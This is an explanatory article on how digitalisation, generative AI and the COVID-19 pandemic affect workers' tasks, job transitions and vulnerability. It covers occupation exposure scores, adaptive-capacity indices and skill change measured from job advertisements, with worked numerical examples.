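# How digitalisation, AI and the COVID-19 pandemic affect workers' skills, job moves and vulnerability

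## How digital technology changes jobs, and what makes a worker vulnerable

Digitalisation is the spread of digital tools at work, such as payroll software, warehouse scanners, video calls and, more recently, generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code on request. Some tools take over part of a person's work, some assist with it, and some create new kinds of work. The OECD, an association of mostly high-income countries, reported in *A digital world of work* (2019) that 57 per cent of workers in the European Union regularly used a computer or smartphone at work in 2015, up from 36 per cent ten years earlier. As the tools change, employers ask for different skills and some workers have to find different jobs. Economists want to know how fast this happens, how easily workers change jobs, and who loses out when they cannot. The COVID-19 pandemic let them study an unusually abrupt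 change, because it shut workplaces and moved offices online within weeks.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Most of this research starts from tasks. A task, such as checking an invoice, is a unit of work that produces something. A job is a set of tasks, and a skill is a worker's ability to do a kind of task.

The distinction matters because machines usually take over some of a job's tasks rather than the whole job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that, ten years on, the American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products cleared by the US regulator, and the profession is short of staff. Hinton was largely right about the software, but radiologists also check a finding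 against the patient's history, decide how urgent it is and sign the report. An ageing population also needs more scans.

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, used tasks to explain why firms and industries that adopted computers also employed more graduates. Their explanation starts from the fact that computers of the time could only follow instructions that somebody had written out in full. They call a task routine if a machine can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules, such as monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line. For many other tasks, nobody can state the rules, even though most adults do them without effort. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi described this in 1966 when he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Autor and colleagues gave driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled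 cheque as examples.

Their model fits in one line:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

Q is output, L_R is routine labour, C is computer capital, L_N is non-routine labour, and β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of non-routine work. Because L_R and C are added together inside the bracket, an employer can replace one with the same amount of the other, so the wage for routine work cannot stay above the price of a computer that does the same amount. When computers get cheaper, that wage falls with them. Non-routine work becomes more valuable because each hour of it is combined with more routine input (a lawyer who can search past cases quickly gives better advice), and workers who can do either kind move into non-routine work.

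To test this, Autor and colleagues combined US employment data for 1960 to 1998 with the Labor Department's ratings of the tasks in each occupation, scaled to average 50 in 1960. Between 1970 and 1998, the score for routine cognitive tasks fell by 8.7 points and that for routine manual tasks by 4.3, while non-routine analytic tasks gained 6.8 and non-routine interactive tasks 11.5. Both routine scores had been rising in the 1960s, before computers spread, which supports their explanation. Industries with more routine work in 1960 also tended to use computers more by 1997. A 10 percentage point difference in the routine share was associated with an average lead of about 13 points in on-the-job computer use. Still, the routine share accounted for only a tenth of the variation in computer adoption between industries, which leaves plenty of room for other influences, and the ratings had limited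 coverage of service occupations.

### Why AI reaches non-routine tasks

In 2003, the need for written rules seemed to set a firm limit on what computers could do. Autor and colleagues mentioned neural networks in a footnote, as a technology under development that had played little part so far. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) explains that machine-learning systems infer patterns from examples, so a programmer no longer has to spell out how to recognise a face or draft a persuasive letter. This is why studies of AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that the technology could do or assist with, find high exposure among well-paid professionals whom earlier software mostly helped.

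Economists disagree about what kind of knowledge AI supplies. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) models generative AI as a source of codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) raises the possibility that AI can encode and apply, at scale, the tacit knowledge people gain through practice. If AI mainly supplies codified knowledge, experienced workers' judgement stays scarce and new graduates have less to offer, but if it also supplies that judgement, experience won't protect workers for long. Both papers rely on theoretical models, so neither can settle what AI does in actual workplaces.

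### Three effects, and one clerk

Automating tasks does not necessarily reduce employment. Acemoglu and Restrepo (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, 2019) developed a task model with three effects. The displacement effect occurs when machines do work that people used to do. The productivity effect occurs when cheaper production lets firms sell more, so they need people for the remaining tasks. The reinstatement effect comes from new tasks in which people have the advantage. In their analysis of industry data, displacement had sped up over the previous three decades while reinstatement and productivity growth had weakened, and these changes together accounted for slower employment growth.

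An office might have 100 clerks who each work 40 hours a week, spending 20 hours on data entry, 12 on customers' queries and 8 on exceptions, such as invoices that do not match orders. If software takes over all the data entry, the work that filled a clerk's week takes 20 hours, so each clerk can handle twice as much. The office then needs 50 clerks if demand stays the same, all 100 if demand doubles, and new hires if it grows further.

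The rule behind these figures, which Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, sets out, is that employment equals demand divided by output per worker. How far demand grows depends on its price elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent. If the price falls in step with the labour needed, a one per cent gain in output per worker changes employment by the elasticity minus one, in per cent. An elasticity above 1 therefore adds jobs and one below 1 removes them. For the office, where the labour per invoice has halved, a constant elasticity gives:

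| Price elasticity of demand | Work the office does (before = 100) | Clerks it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 141 | 71 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 283 | 141 |

In the table, wages are the only cost and customers get the whole saving. An office that kept the saving as profit instead of lowering its price would stay near 50 clerks. New tasks also change the result. If somebody must spend four hours checking the software's entries for every 40 hours of the old work, that work takes 24 hours instead of 20, and with flat demand the office keeps 60 clerks.

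Both outcomes have occurred, sometimes in the same industry. Bessen reports that output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the 19th century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so mills hired more workers. He estimates the elasticity of US demand for cotton at 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995. When cloth was expensive, people could not afford it for most of the uses they had for it, and each price cut made more of those uses affordable. By the late 20th century, they had all the cloth they wanted. Employment of production workers in the main US weaving industry fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, partly because of imports. Steel and cars followed the same pattern. All three are manufactured goods, though, and nobody knows how strongly demand for legal advice or bookkeeping would now respond to lower prices.

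Bessen's rule also assumes that people do the extra work when demand grows. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) drops that assumption and simulates a labour market in which AI systems compete for the new positions too. With an elasticity of 1.5, which would add jobs under Bessen's rule, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points. With an elasticity of 4, it rises by 0.7 points. At 1.5, reduced hiring accounts for 13.0 of the 21.6 workers who drop out of employment, and layoffs account for the other 8.6. The simulation cannot predict how high unemployment will go, but it shows that Bessen's threshold of 1 applies only to technologies that need people to work alongside them, and that much of the harm could fall on people whom firms never hire.

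Even where the number of jobs stays the same, the same people may not fill them. Autor and Thompson compare two US occupations that both lost routine tasks to computers over about four decades. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39 per cent while their employment fell by 32 per cent. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13 per cent while their employment grew by 175 per cent. Software took over the simple parts of accounting clerks' work and left the difficult reconciliations, which fewer people could do. For inventory clerks, it took over the tracking and pricing that had required training, so almost anyone could now apply. The boom in online shopping must have added to the growth in inventory clerks' employment, but Autor and Thompson find the same link between expertise and pay across 303 occupations from 1980 to 2018. The clerks in the example resemble the accounting clerks. Without data entry,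 their week is 60 per cent queries and 40 per cent exceptions, and some of the original 100 may not be good at either.

### Mismatch, transitions and vulnerability

Economists use the broad term skill mismatch when workers' skills or qualifications do not fit their jobs. Vertical mismatch means that a worker has more or less education or skill than the job requires. Skill underutilisation means that a job leaves some of a worker's skills unused. Horizontal mismatch means that a worker is employed outside their field of training, as when a trained biologist sells insurance. McGuinness, Pouliakas and Redmond (2018), in *Skills Mismatch*, also include skill gaps (current staff lack skills their jobs require), skill shortages (employers cannot find suitable applicants) and skill obsolescence (skills decay or are no longer useful).

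These forms of mismatch do not rise and fall together, and estimates depend heavily on who is surveyed. *Skill Mismatches, Concepts, Measurement and Policy Approaches* (McGuinness, 2022) notes that researchers usually measure overeducation and overskilling by surveying workers, and skill gaps and shortages by surveying employers. *Vertical and Horizontal Mismatch in the UK*, from the London economic research institute NIESR, found that about 30 per cent of graduates in Britain have more education than their job needs and 34 per cent work outside their field. Not all of these overeducated graduates have unused skills, because certificates are a poor guide to what people can do years after earning them. The OECD paper *Right for the Job* found that only about 40 per cent of over-qualified workers in the European countries it covered felt able to cope with more demanding tasks.

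A worker whose tasks change can adapt within the occupation or leave it. Here, a transition is a move from one job or occupation to another. It can involve a new employer, a new occupation or both. Workers may move by choice or because they are forced to, and they may start the new job immediately or spend months without work. A displaced worker is someone who lost a job through a layoff or closure. Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, expects forced moves to be the main harm from automation, even without mass unemployment, because some industries will shrink while others grow, and the growing ones may need different skills.

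The harm from a forced job move depends on the worker's adaptive capacity, meaning their ability to get through a job loss. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, built an index of adaptive capacity for 356 US occupations from workers' readily available savings, the transferability of their skills, the density of jobs where they live, and their age. Workers are vulnerable when they are likely to lose their work and have little capacity to recover. A well-paid software developer may therefore be highly exposed to AI but not very vulnerable. AI may also pose little danger to a cleaner, even one with no savings.

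Exposure and capacity tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.5. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 per cent of the workforce studied, combine high exposure with capacity in the bottom quarter, and they are mostly in clerical and administrative jobs. High exposure does not mean a job will be lost, so neither figure is an estimate of how many people will lose work. The index also gives everyone in an occupation the same score, so it does not distinguish a secretary with no savings from one with a paid-off house. Its components also have different effects. Savings let people search for longer, but most of the studies that Manning and Aguirre review find that the extra time does little for pay in the next job.

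### The pandemic

The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020, and within weeks governments in much of the world had closed schools, restaurants and shops. Employers sent home staff who could work from a laptop. People who had to be present to do their jobs either kept going in, as nurses and supermarket workers did, or stopped working. Many European governments paid to keep those who stopped on their employers' payrolls. Germany expanded its short-time work scheme, in which the state replaces part of the pay for hours that an employer cuts. Britain created a furlough scheme, which ran until September 2021 and guaranteed employees 80 per cent of their wages up to a cap. The United States relied more on larger unemployment benefits and on forgivable loans to firms that kept their staff. Many countries loosened restrictions in the summer of 2020, tightened them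 again that winter and reopened for longer in 2021 as vaccination spread. Autor (2024) notes in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* that four years after the pandemic began, US unemployment was back at its earlier low and total employment was nearly three million above its previous peak.

### Two statistical methods

Autor and colleagues wrote in 2003 that the ideal experiment for learning how computers changed work would be to make computing cheap in only one of two identical economies. Nobody can run this experiment, so researchers look for approximations.

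Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. For example, if employment falls from 100 to 90 in offices that get a new tool and from 100 to 96 in similar offices without it, the estimated effect is a loss of 6 jobs, because 4 of the 10 would probably have gone anyway. This works only if employment in the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the tool, so researchers check whether it did in earlier years. The pandemic makes that assumption much less plausible because it affected industries such as restaurants and software very differently.

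An instrumental variable helps when firms that adopt a technology, such as office software, already differ from those that don't, perhaps because they were growing. The researcher looks for an outside influence on adoption, such as fast broadband that happened to reach some towns first. If firms in those towns are 20 percentage points more likely to adopt the software and employ 2 per cent fewer clerks on average, the estimated effect of adoption is 2 divided by 0.20, or 10 per cent fewer clerks, among firms that adopted because of the broadband. The instrument, here broadband, must affect jobs only through the software. But broadband also lets people shop online, which can close local stores and the offices that serve them, and the estimate would then wrongly count those job losses as effects of the software.

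## Scoring occupations for remote work, automation and AI

To compare affected workers with unaffected ones, researchers must first decide who is affected. Few datasets record which tools a person uses at work, so most studies score each occupation and give everyone in it the same score. The scores are usually based on O\*NET, a US Labor Department database that lists the tasks in each occupation and contains workers' survey answers about how they do them. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) uses a release with 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs.

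### From a task list to a score

The best-known AI scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, a team led from OpenAI. The earlier example of invoice clerks helps explain their method. The clerks spend 20 hours a week on data entry, 12 on customers' queries and 8 on exceptions.

A rater, either a person or a language model, judges whether an AI system could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering its quality. If not, the task goes in class E0. If a general-purpose chatbot would be enough, it goes in E1. If the saving needs extra software built around the model, it goes in E2. (Class E3, for tasks that depend on understanding images, counts the same as E2.) Suppose the rater puts data entry in E1 and exceptions in E0. Queries go in E2, because the answers sit in an order system that the chatbot cannot reach. E1 counts as 1, E2 as 0.5 and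 E0 as 0, and each value then gets the task's share of the working week as its weight:

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65

Halving the time spent on data entry saves 10 hours a week, and halving the time spent on queries saves another 6 if the employer pays for the connection to the order system. Together these savings come to 40 per cent of a 40-hour week, so a score of 0.65 does not mean that AI can do 65 per cent of the job. The saving could be larger than 40 per cent because the rubric sets only a minimum.

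Researchers also choose how to weight the tasks. Mouchel and colleagues use workers' survey answers to estimate the share of time spent on each task, whereas Eloundou and colleagues distinguish only between an occupation's core and supplemental tasks. Weighting the clerk's three tasks equally would give a score of 0.5.

### Why 47 per cent became 9 per cent

Scores like these became famous a decade before the ChatGPT-era studies. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) worked with machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not. They trained a statistical model on those labels and used it to score 702 occupations from O\*NET ratings of dexterity, creativity and social skill. Occupations with a probability of automation above 0.7 employed 47 per cent of American workers. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn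 (2016) used the same threshold and found that 9 per cent of workers were in jobs above it, both in the United States and on average across 21 countries.

The gap arises because Frey and Osborne scored whole occupations, while Arntz and colleagues scored individual workers. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 per cent probability of automation, so every bookkeeping clerk counted as at risk. Arntz and colleagues used an OECD survey in which workers reported their tasks, and only 24 per cent of bookkeeping clerks did their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. They estimated how Frey and Osborne's probabilities varied with these tasks and gave each worker a separate score.

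A threshold makes the difference between scoring whole occupations and scoring individual workers look bigger than it is. If an occupation of ten people has a score of 0.75, all ten count as above a threshold of 0.7. If the same ten are scored individually, six might get 0.65 and four might get 0.90. The average is still 0.75, but only four people are above the threshold.

Scoring individuals describes today's jobs more accurately, because people with the same job title do different work. It may still understate what can change, since a firm can reorganise so that a clerk's meetings are no longer necessary. Neither figure is much use for assessing today's AI. *Towards the Terminator Economy* (2024) built an index of exposure to generative AI that correlates negatively with Frey and Osborne's, which focuses more on robotics and routine work.

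### Who could work from home, and who could catch the virus

In spring 2020, it was urgent to know which jobs could continue outside the workplace. Dingel and Neiman (2020) used the same database to estimate this in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* Gallacher (2024) explains in *Remote Work and AI* that they used O\*NET's data on working conditions and activities to score an occupation 1 if people could do it entirely from home and 0 if not. They ruled out occupations that involved, for instance, daily outdoor work or operating vehicles. They found that 37 per cent of US jobs could be done entirely from home, and that these jobs accounted for 46 per cent of all wages.

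A 0-or-1 score suits a lockdown, when the workplace is either open or shut. It is cruder afterwards, because it gives a software engineer and a call-centre agent the same score for ability to work remotely and does not measure how well they would do it.

Employers who worry about infection have an extra reason to replace people with machines. In *COVID-19 and Implications for Automation*, Chernoff and Warman (2020) therefore looked for occupations with both high automation potential and a high risk of transmitting the virus. In the United States, women with low to mid-level wages and education faced the highest combined risk, and the pattern held in data for 25 other countries.

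Infection risk depends on where people work and how close they stand to others, while automation risk depends on the tasks they do. A nurse has a high infection risk and a low automation risk, a payroll clerk has the reverse, and a supermarket cashier has a high risk of both. Chernoff and Warman identified jobs that employers had a motive and the means to automate, but this isn't evidence that employers automated them.

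### What language models can reach

According to *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), Eloundou and colleagues' main result was that 80 per cent of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed to language models. For 19 per cent, at least half the tasks were exposed. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) calculates average exposure scores by broad occupational group, which range from 0.069 in construction and extraction to 0.741 in computing and mathematics.

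The scores depend heavily on the half credit for tasks that need extra software. Eloundou and colleagues also published versions with no credit and full credit, as *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) explains, but most later studies use the half-credit version. Mouchel and colleagues tested how much this choice matters by having seven open-weight language models rate every task again, using a 2026 version of the rubric that assumes an AI system can browse the web and use office software. They also gave the models recent news and research about each task and details of working conditions, and told them to identify what takes up most of the task's time. The table shows the number of US workers, in millions, in occupations that score above 0.5.

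| Credit for tasks needing extra software or vision | 2023 scores | 2026 scores | 2026 scores fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The count rises more than thirteenfold from the top of the 2023 column to the bottom, with no change in what AI can do. The 2026 scores vary less because the newer raters put only 12 to 24 per cent of tasks in the extra-software and vision classes, against 41 per cent in 2023. Mouchel and colleagues call the credit a choice that no data can settle, which seems slightly too strong. Researchers could answer a question about this year by counting how many employers have already connected AI to their order systems, though they would have to guess about the next decade.

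The scores also depend on the instructions given to the models. Without the extra information and the instruction about time, the same seven models put 69.0 million workers above 0.5 instead of 39.0 million. In the version fitted to Claude use, some occupations' scores changed greatly from 2023. Court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89. One weakness of the new scores is that all seven models are small enough to run on a single graphics processor, but they are used to rate what much stronger systems can do.

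Lund and colleagues report a more worrying result from Yin and colleagues, who used three newer models to apply the original 2023 rubric. The models' average exposure scores differed by a factor of 3.6. Their scores differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix physical and mental work, where a list of separate tasks describes the job poorly.

Rankings of occupations look steadier. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores occupations by whether AI could learn their tasks through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Its scores correlate at 0.91 to 0.92 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, but the correlation drops to between 0.38 and 0.43 among tasks that do not require physical work. The overall agreement therefore comes partly from both methods judging that a chatbot cannot do physical work. They agree much less about which office tasks it can do, so the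 high overall correlation is little help in comparing accountants with lawyers.

### Scores from recorded use

Measures based on how people actually use AI still depend partly on these judgements. Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at Anthropic, match anonymised conversations with the company's AI system, Claude, to O\*NET tasks. According to the formula set out by Mouchel and colleagues, a task scores above zero only if it appears at least 100 times in the data and Eloundou and colleagues' method gave it 0.5 or more. It then scores between 0.5 and 1, with a higher score when people hand the task over to Claude than when they work on it with Claude.

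Suppose the clerks' data entry passes both tests and scores 0.8. Queries appear only 60 times, so they score zero. Exceptions also score zero because the 2023 rater put them in E0, no matter how often clerks ask Claude about them. Data entry takes half the clerks' time, so the occupation's time-weighted score is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40.

The usage score therefore includes the theoretical score it might otherwise be used to check. For this reason, *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) warns against treating such a hybrid as independent evidence of adoption. Zeros are also hard to interpret. Only 7.6 per cent of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues matched had any recorded use, and a lawyer's use of specialist legal software does not appear in Claude's data. Recorded use also does not prove that AI saves much time. Mouchel and colleagues' fitted scores put 304 of the 1,288 tasks with recorded use in the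 unexposed class, mostly because AI could help with some drafting but the task takes time for other reasons.

*Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) finds that computer programmers, market research analysts, financial analysts and software testers rank high on both theoretical AI exposure and actual use. Surveys offer a cleaner check because they are not tied to one company's product. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked a nationally representative sample of US workers how they used generative AI in their jobs, and found that exposure scores explain only some of the pattern. Manning and Aguirre cite the same team's earlier estimate of the correlation between exposure and adoption across occupations, which was about 0.67. Squaring that gives 0.45, so exposure accounts for a little under half of the variation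 in adoption across occupations.

### The same offices on both maps

Many of the people who could work from home in 2020 now work in the occupations most exposed to AI. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, compared Eloundou and colleagues' AI exposure scores with a measure of remote work by Hansen and colleagues and found a rank correlation of 0.77. Software developers, technical writers and management consultants rank near the top on both measures, while electricians, janitors and construction labourers rank near the bottom. Gallacher compared Dingel and Neiman's remote-work score with a different AI measure, based on the abilities an occupation needs, and found that AI exposure accounts for 75 per cent of the variation in remote-work potential across 22 broad occupational groups. That is a correlation of about 0.87, but groups this broad hide a good deal of variation within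 them.

Jobs that can be done from home overlap with those exposed to AI because their inputs and outputs are words, numbers and images on a screen, which a language model can also work with. An electrician has to be in the building, which put the job at risk in a lockdown but also means that a chatbot can do little of the work.

del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) compared AI exposure measures from many studies and found that they converge on high-wage jobs as the most exposed. Mouchel and colleagues calculate from the 2023 scores that average exposure is 0.498 for the best-paid fifth of US workers and 0.177 for the worst-paid fifth. In 2020, being able to work at home mostly protected better-paid workers, the same group whose jobs are now rated most exposed to change from AI. However, a low remote-work score and a high AI score do not imply equal harm. A waiter whose restaurant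 closed had no work the next day, whereas a consultant with a high AI score may just finish reports sooner.

The overlap also makes changes in hiring harder to explain. If hiring of junior staff falls in exposed occupations after 2022, the cause may be AI or remote work, which makes new recruits harder to train. Lambert and Schindler argue that studies using only an AI score cannot distinguish between these explanations.

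### Who could cope with losing the job

None of these scores measures what would happen to a worker who did lose the job. Manning and Aguirre's index of adaptive capacity, introduced earlier, tries to fill that gap for US occupations with four measures:

- Savings: the median worker's wealth without home, business and vehicle equity, minus unsecured debt. The index uses the logarithm, so an extra $1,000 matters more to someone with little.
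- Skill transferability: how similar the occupation's skills and activities are to those of all other occupations, with more weight on large occupations and on those that official projections expect to grow.
- Local job density: workers per square mile in the areas where people in the occupation live. It covers all jobs, not just those the worker could do.
- Age: the share of workers who are 55 or over, which lowers the score.

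Manning and Aguirre first cap extreme values at the 1st and 99th percentiles. They convert each measure into standard deviations from the average worker's occupation, reverse the sign for age, and take a plain average of the four measures. For example, an occupation might be 0.8 below average on savings, 0.2 above on transferability, 0.1 below on density and 0.5 above on the share of older workers. Its average would be (−0.8 + 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.5) / 4 = −0.3. They then rank occupations by this average, so a final score of 0.30 would mean that an occupation's typical worker has more capacity than 30 per cent of US workers.

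A rank doesn't measure how much anyone would lose, since the ranking would hardly change if every American's savings doubled. But it can separate occupations that look alike on exposure, as these figures from the paper show.

| Occupation | AI exposure (%) | Adaptive capacity (percentile) | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial and investment analysts | 50 | 99 | 341,000 |
| Office clerks, general | 50 | 22 | 2.5 million |
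| Computer and information systems managers | 56 | 99 | 646,000 |
| Court, municipal and license clerks | 58 | 11 | 170,000 |
| Software quality assurance analysts and testers | 60 | 97 | 200,000 |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 62 | 23 | 831,000 |

About 71 per cent of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter are in occupations with above-median capacity, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if exposure and capacity were unrelated. Most of the connection comes from savings, which have a correlation of 0.59 with exposure, compared with 0.43 for job density and only 0.23 for skill transferability. Highly exposed professionals can afford a long job search, but the index provides weaker evidence that their skills will fit another job.

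Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, estimate that women make up 86 per cent of the 6.1 million workers with high exposure to AI and bottom-quarter capacity to adapt. These workers account for a larger share of employment in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, where universities and governments employ many clerks. But the differences between places are small, with the share falling between 3.1 and 5.2 per cent in 90 per cent of the urban areas studied.

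Adding up the paper's employment figures shows that ten occupations account for all 6.1 million. General office clerks make up 2.5 million, and secretaries outside law, medicine and executive offices another 1.7 million. Office clerks are at the 22nd percentile of capacity, just below the cut-off at the 25th. If the cut-off were the 20th, office clerks, medical secretaries and insurance agents would drop out, and the total would fall to 2.3 million.

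This sensitivity may help explain why two sets of figures are in circulation. The study is a chapter in a National Bureau of Economic Research book. In an undated abstract on the book's web page, Manning and Aguirre give 34.7 million highly exposed workers, 23.9 million of them with above-median capacity, and 3.3 million with low capacity. These figures cover 300 occupations and 91.9 per cent of the workforce. The full paper, dated 9 January 2026, covers 356 occupations and 95.9 per cent of the workforce, and the bureau also files that version as the chapter's text. The smaller figures are therefore probably from an earlier draft.

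Neither abstract explains the change. The larger sample must account for some of it, but coverage grew by only 4 percentage points while the vulnerable group nearly doubled. One large occupation joining the sample or crossing a cut-off could explain most of the increase, since office clerks alone could account for 2.5 million of the extra 2.8 million. The January figures are the ones to use, as long as readers understand that the 6.1 million depends on a cut-off that could reasonably have been set elsewhere.

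### What an occupation's average leaves out

Papanikolaou (2025), in *Discussion of "AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers…"*, a published comment on an earlier draft, accepts that the question is important but objects to moving so quickly from exposure to job loss. Two occupations can have the same average exposure and very different prospects. Workers can spend the time AI saves them on the rest of the job if it heavily affects only a few tasks, but not if it affects every task somewhat. An economist whose software fills in expense claims is therefore in a better position than a telephone operator facing an automatic exchange. Papanikolaou cites joint research with Hampole and colleagues, which found that higher average exposure reduced employment in an occupation, while exposure concentrated in a few tasks offset the loss.

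Papanikolaou also notes that an occupation can grow while the people already in it lose out. Using data on US earnings from 1980 to 2010, he, Kogan and colleagues found that technologies that raised demand for an occupation still slightly reduced the earnings of its existing workers, while new entrants gained. The losses were largest for older workers and for those who earned more than their colleagues, perhaps because their pay reflected skills that the new technology made less useful. This complicates an index that treats the well-off as safer, since the people with the most savings in an occupation may also have the most pay to lose.

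There are smaller objections to the index's construction. It leaves out housing, which is many families' main form of saving, although a house is hard to sell quickly and can tie its owner to a place with few jobs. It also weights its components equally, which implies that one standard deviation of savings helps as much as one of transferable skill. Manning and Aguirre chose equal weights for simplicity, but Papanikolaou would prefer weights based on evidence about how much each factor protects people who lose their jobs. The positive link between exposure and capacity holds in Manning and colleagues' alternative versions of the index, but they warn that the scores of individual occupations are more sensitive.

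Giving everyone in an occupation the same score can mislead, even at the top of the index. Computer network architects are at the 99th percentile, but Manning and colleagues note that a 56-year-old who has spent a whole career at one small IT company in a smaller market may have a harder time than a 30-year-old in San Francisco who has worked in several industries.

The evidence behind the index comes mostly from local layoffs, after which employers were still hiring in related occupations. A payroll clerk who loses a job in such a layoff can apply to be an office clerk or a medical secretary. If AI reduced hiring in all three occupations at once, having similar skills would help much less.

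## Job advertisements and the speed of skill change

An occupational score describes a job at one point in time, so it cannot measure how fast the job is changing. Researchers measure that by comparing the skills employers asked for in different years, and job advertisements are the most detailed record of those requirements. Advertisements also show changes within an occupation that don't appear in employment totals. For example, a country may have as many bookkeepers as it did ten years ago, even though employers now expect new ones to know different software.

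### From an advertisement to a list of skills

Most of the US studies use data from Burning Glass Technologies, which later became part of Lightcast. Its software collects advertisements from about 40,000 job boards and company websites, deletes duplicates, and records the job title, occupation, employer, place, and any education or experience required. It then searches the text for words and phrases on a long list of skills. Hershbein and Kahn (2016), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, give the example of teamwork, where the software counts "team work" and variants such as "ability to work as a team" as one skill.

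Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, used 22.7 million job advertisements from 2007 and 2019 that listed 15,003 different skills in total. The skills ranged from vague ones, such as problem-solving, to specific ones, such as JavaScript or drawing blood, and the average advertisement listed nine. About 80 per cent of the advertisements came from 2019, partly because employers had moved their hiring online.

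### Adding up the changes

Deming and Noray calculate the share of an occupation's advertisements that mention a skill in each year, take the difference and ignore its sign. They then add up the differences for all skills:

Skill change = Σ |share in 2019 − share in 2007|

For the invoice clerks, with only three skills and invented shares, the sum looks like this:

| Skill | Share in 2007 | Share in 2019 | Absolute change |
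|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Invoice-matching software | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Customer service | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.30 | 1.35 | 0.55 |

If the changes kept their plus and minus signs, the fall in data entry would cancel the rise in software and the job would seem hardly to have changed. Deming and Noray also correct for advertisements getting longer by multiplying the result by the ratio of total skills listed in 2007 to total skills listed in 2019. If the number of advertisements is the same in both years, this gives 0.55 × 1.30 / 1.35 = 0.53.

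The average score across real occupations is 3.01. If every advertisement swapped one skill for another, the score would be 2, because one share would fall from 1 to 0 and another would rise from 0 to 1. A score of 3.01 is therefore equivalent to replacing about one and a half of the nine skills in a typical advertisement between 2007 and 2019, so employers still asked for most of the same skills.

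| Occupational group | Skill change, 2007–2019 |
|---|---|
| Computer occupations | 4.80 |
| Advertising, marketing and sales managers | 4.04 |
| Engineers | 3.77 |
| Financial specialists | 3.75 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 3.44 |
| Primary and secondary school teachers | 1.64 |
| Cooks and food preparation workers | 1.38 |
| Motor vehicle operators | 1.27 |

Secretaries' work was already changing faster than average before generative AI arrived. Many secretaries are also in the group that Manning and Aguirre found to be highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to cope with losing a job.

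Deming and Noray also count new skills, which they define as those that appeared at least 1,000 times in 2019 and were either absent in 2007 or 20 times rarer. When they compared advertisements by the same employer for the same occupation in the same city, about 29 per cent of those from 2019 listed at least one new skill. The share was 47 per cent in computer and mathematical jobs and under 20 per cent in education and law. Specific software accounts for about a third of the overall skill turnover. For example, Python and R became more common, while Adobe Flash and the page-layout program QuarkXPress became less common.

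The low scores for teaching and healthcare may be misleading. Many of these jobs require a licence, so if medical schools start teaching a new technique, hospitals have no need to mention it in their advertisements. Some occupations also have longer advertisements, which have more room to change, and the measure does not correct for this.

### What fast change does to pay

Experience usually raises pay because people get better at their work. Deming and Noray's model adds a force in the other direction, since practice at a task is worth less once employers stop needing it. A worker's pay in year t of a career is

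w × [H + (t − 1)a] × (1 − d)^(t−1)

where w is the general level of pay in that career, H is what the worker learned at university, a is what they learn each year on the job, and d is the share of tasks that are new each year.

Suppose all graduates start with H = 10 and learn 1 unit a year. In a fast-changing career, w is 1.4 and d is 5 per cent. In a slower-changing one, w is 1 and d is 3 per cent. The fast-changing career pays 14 at the start and 16.8 after ten years, while the slower one pays 10 and then 14.7. Pay rises in both, but the fast-changing career's lead shrinks from 40 per cent to 14 per cent.

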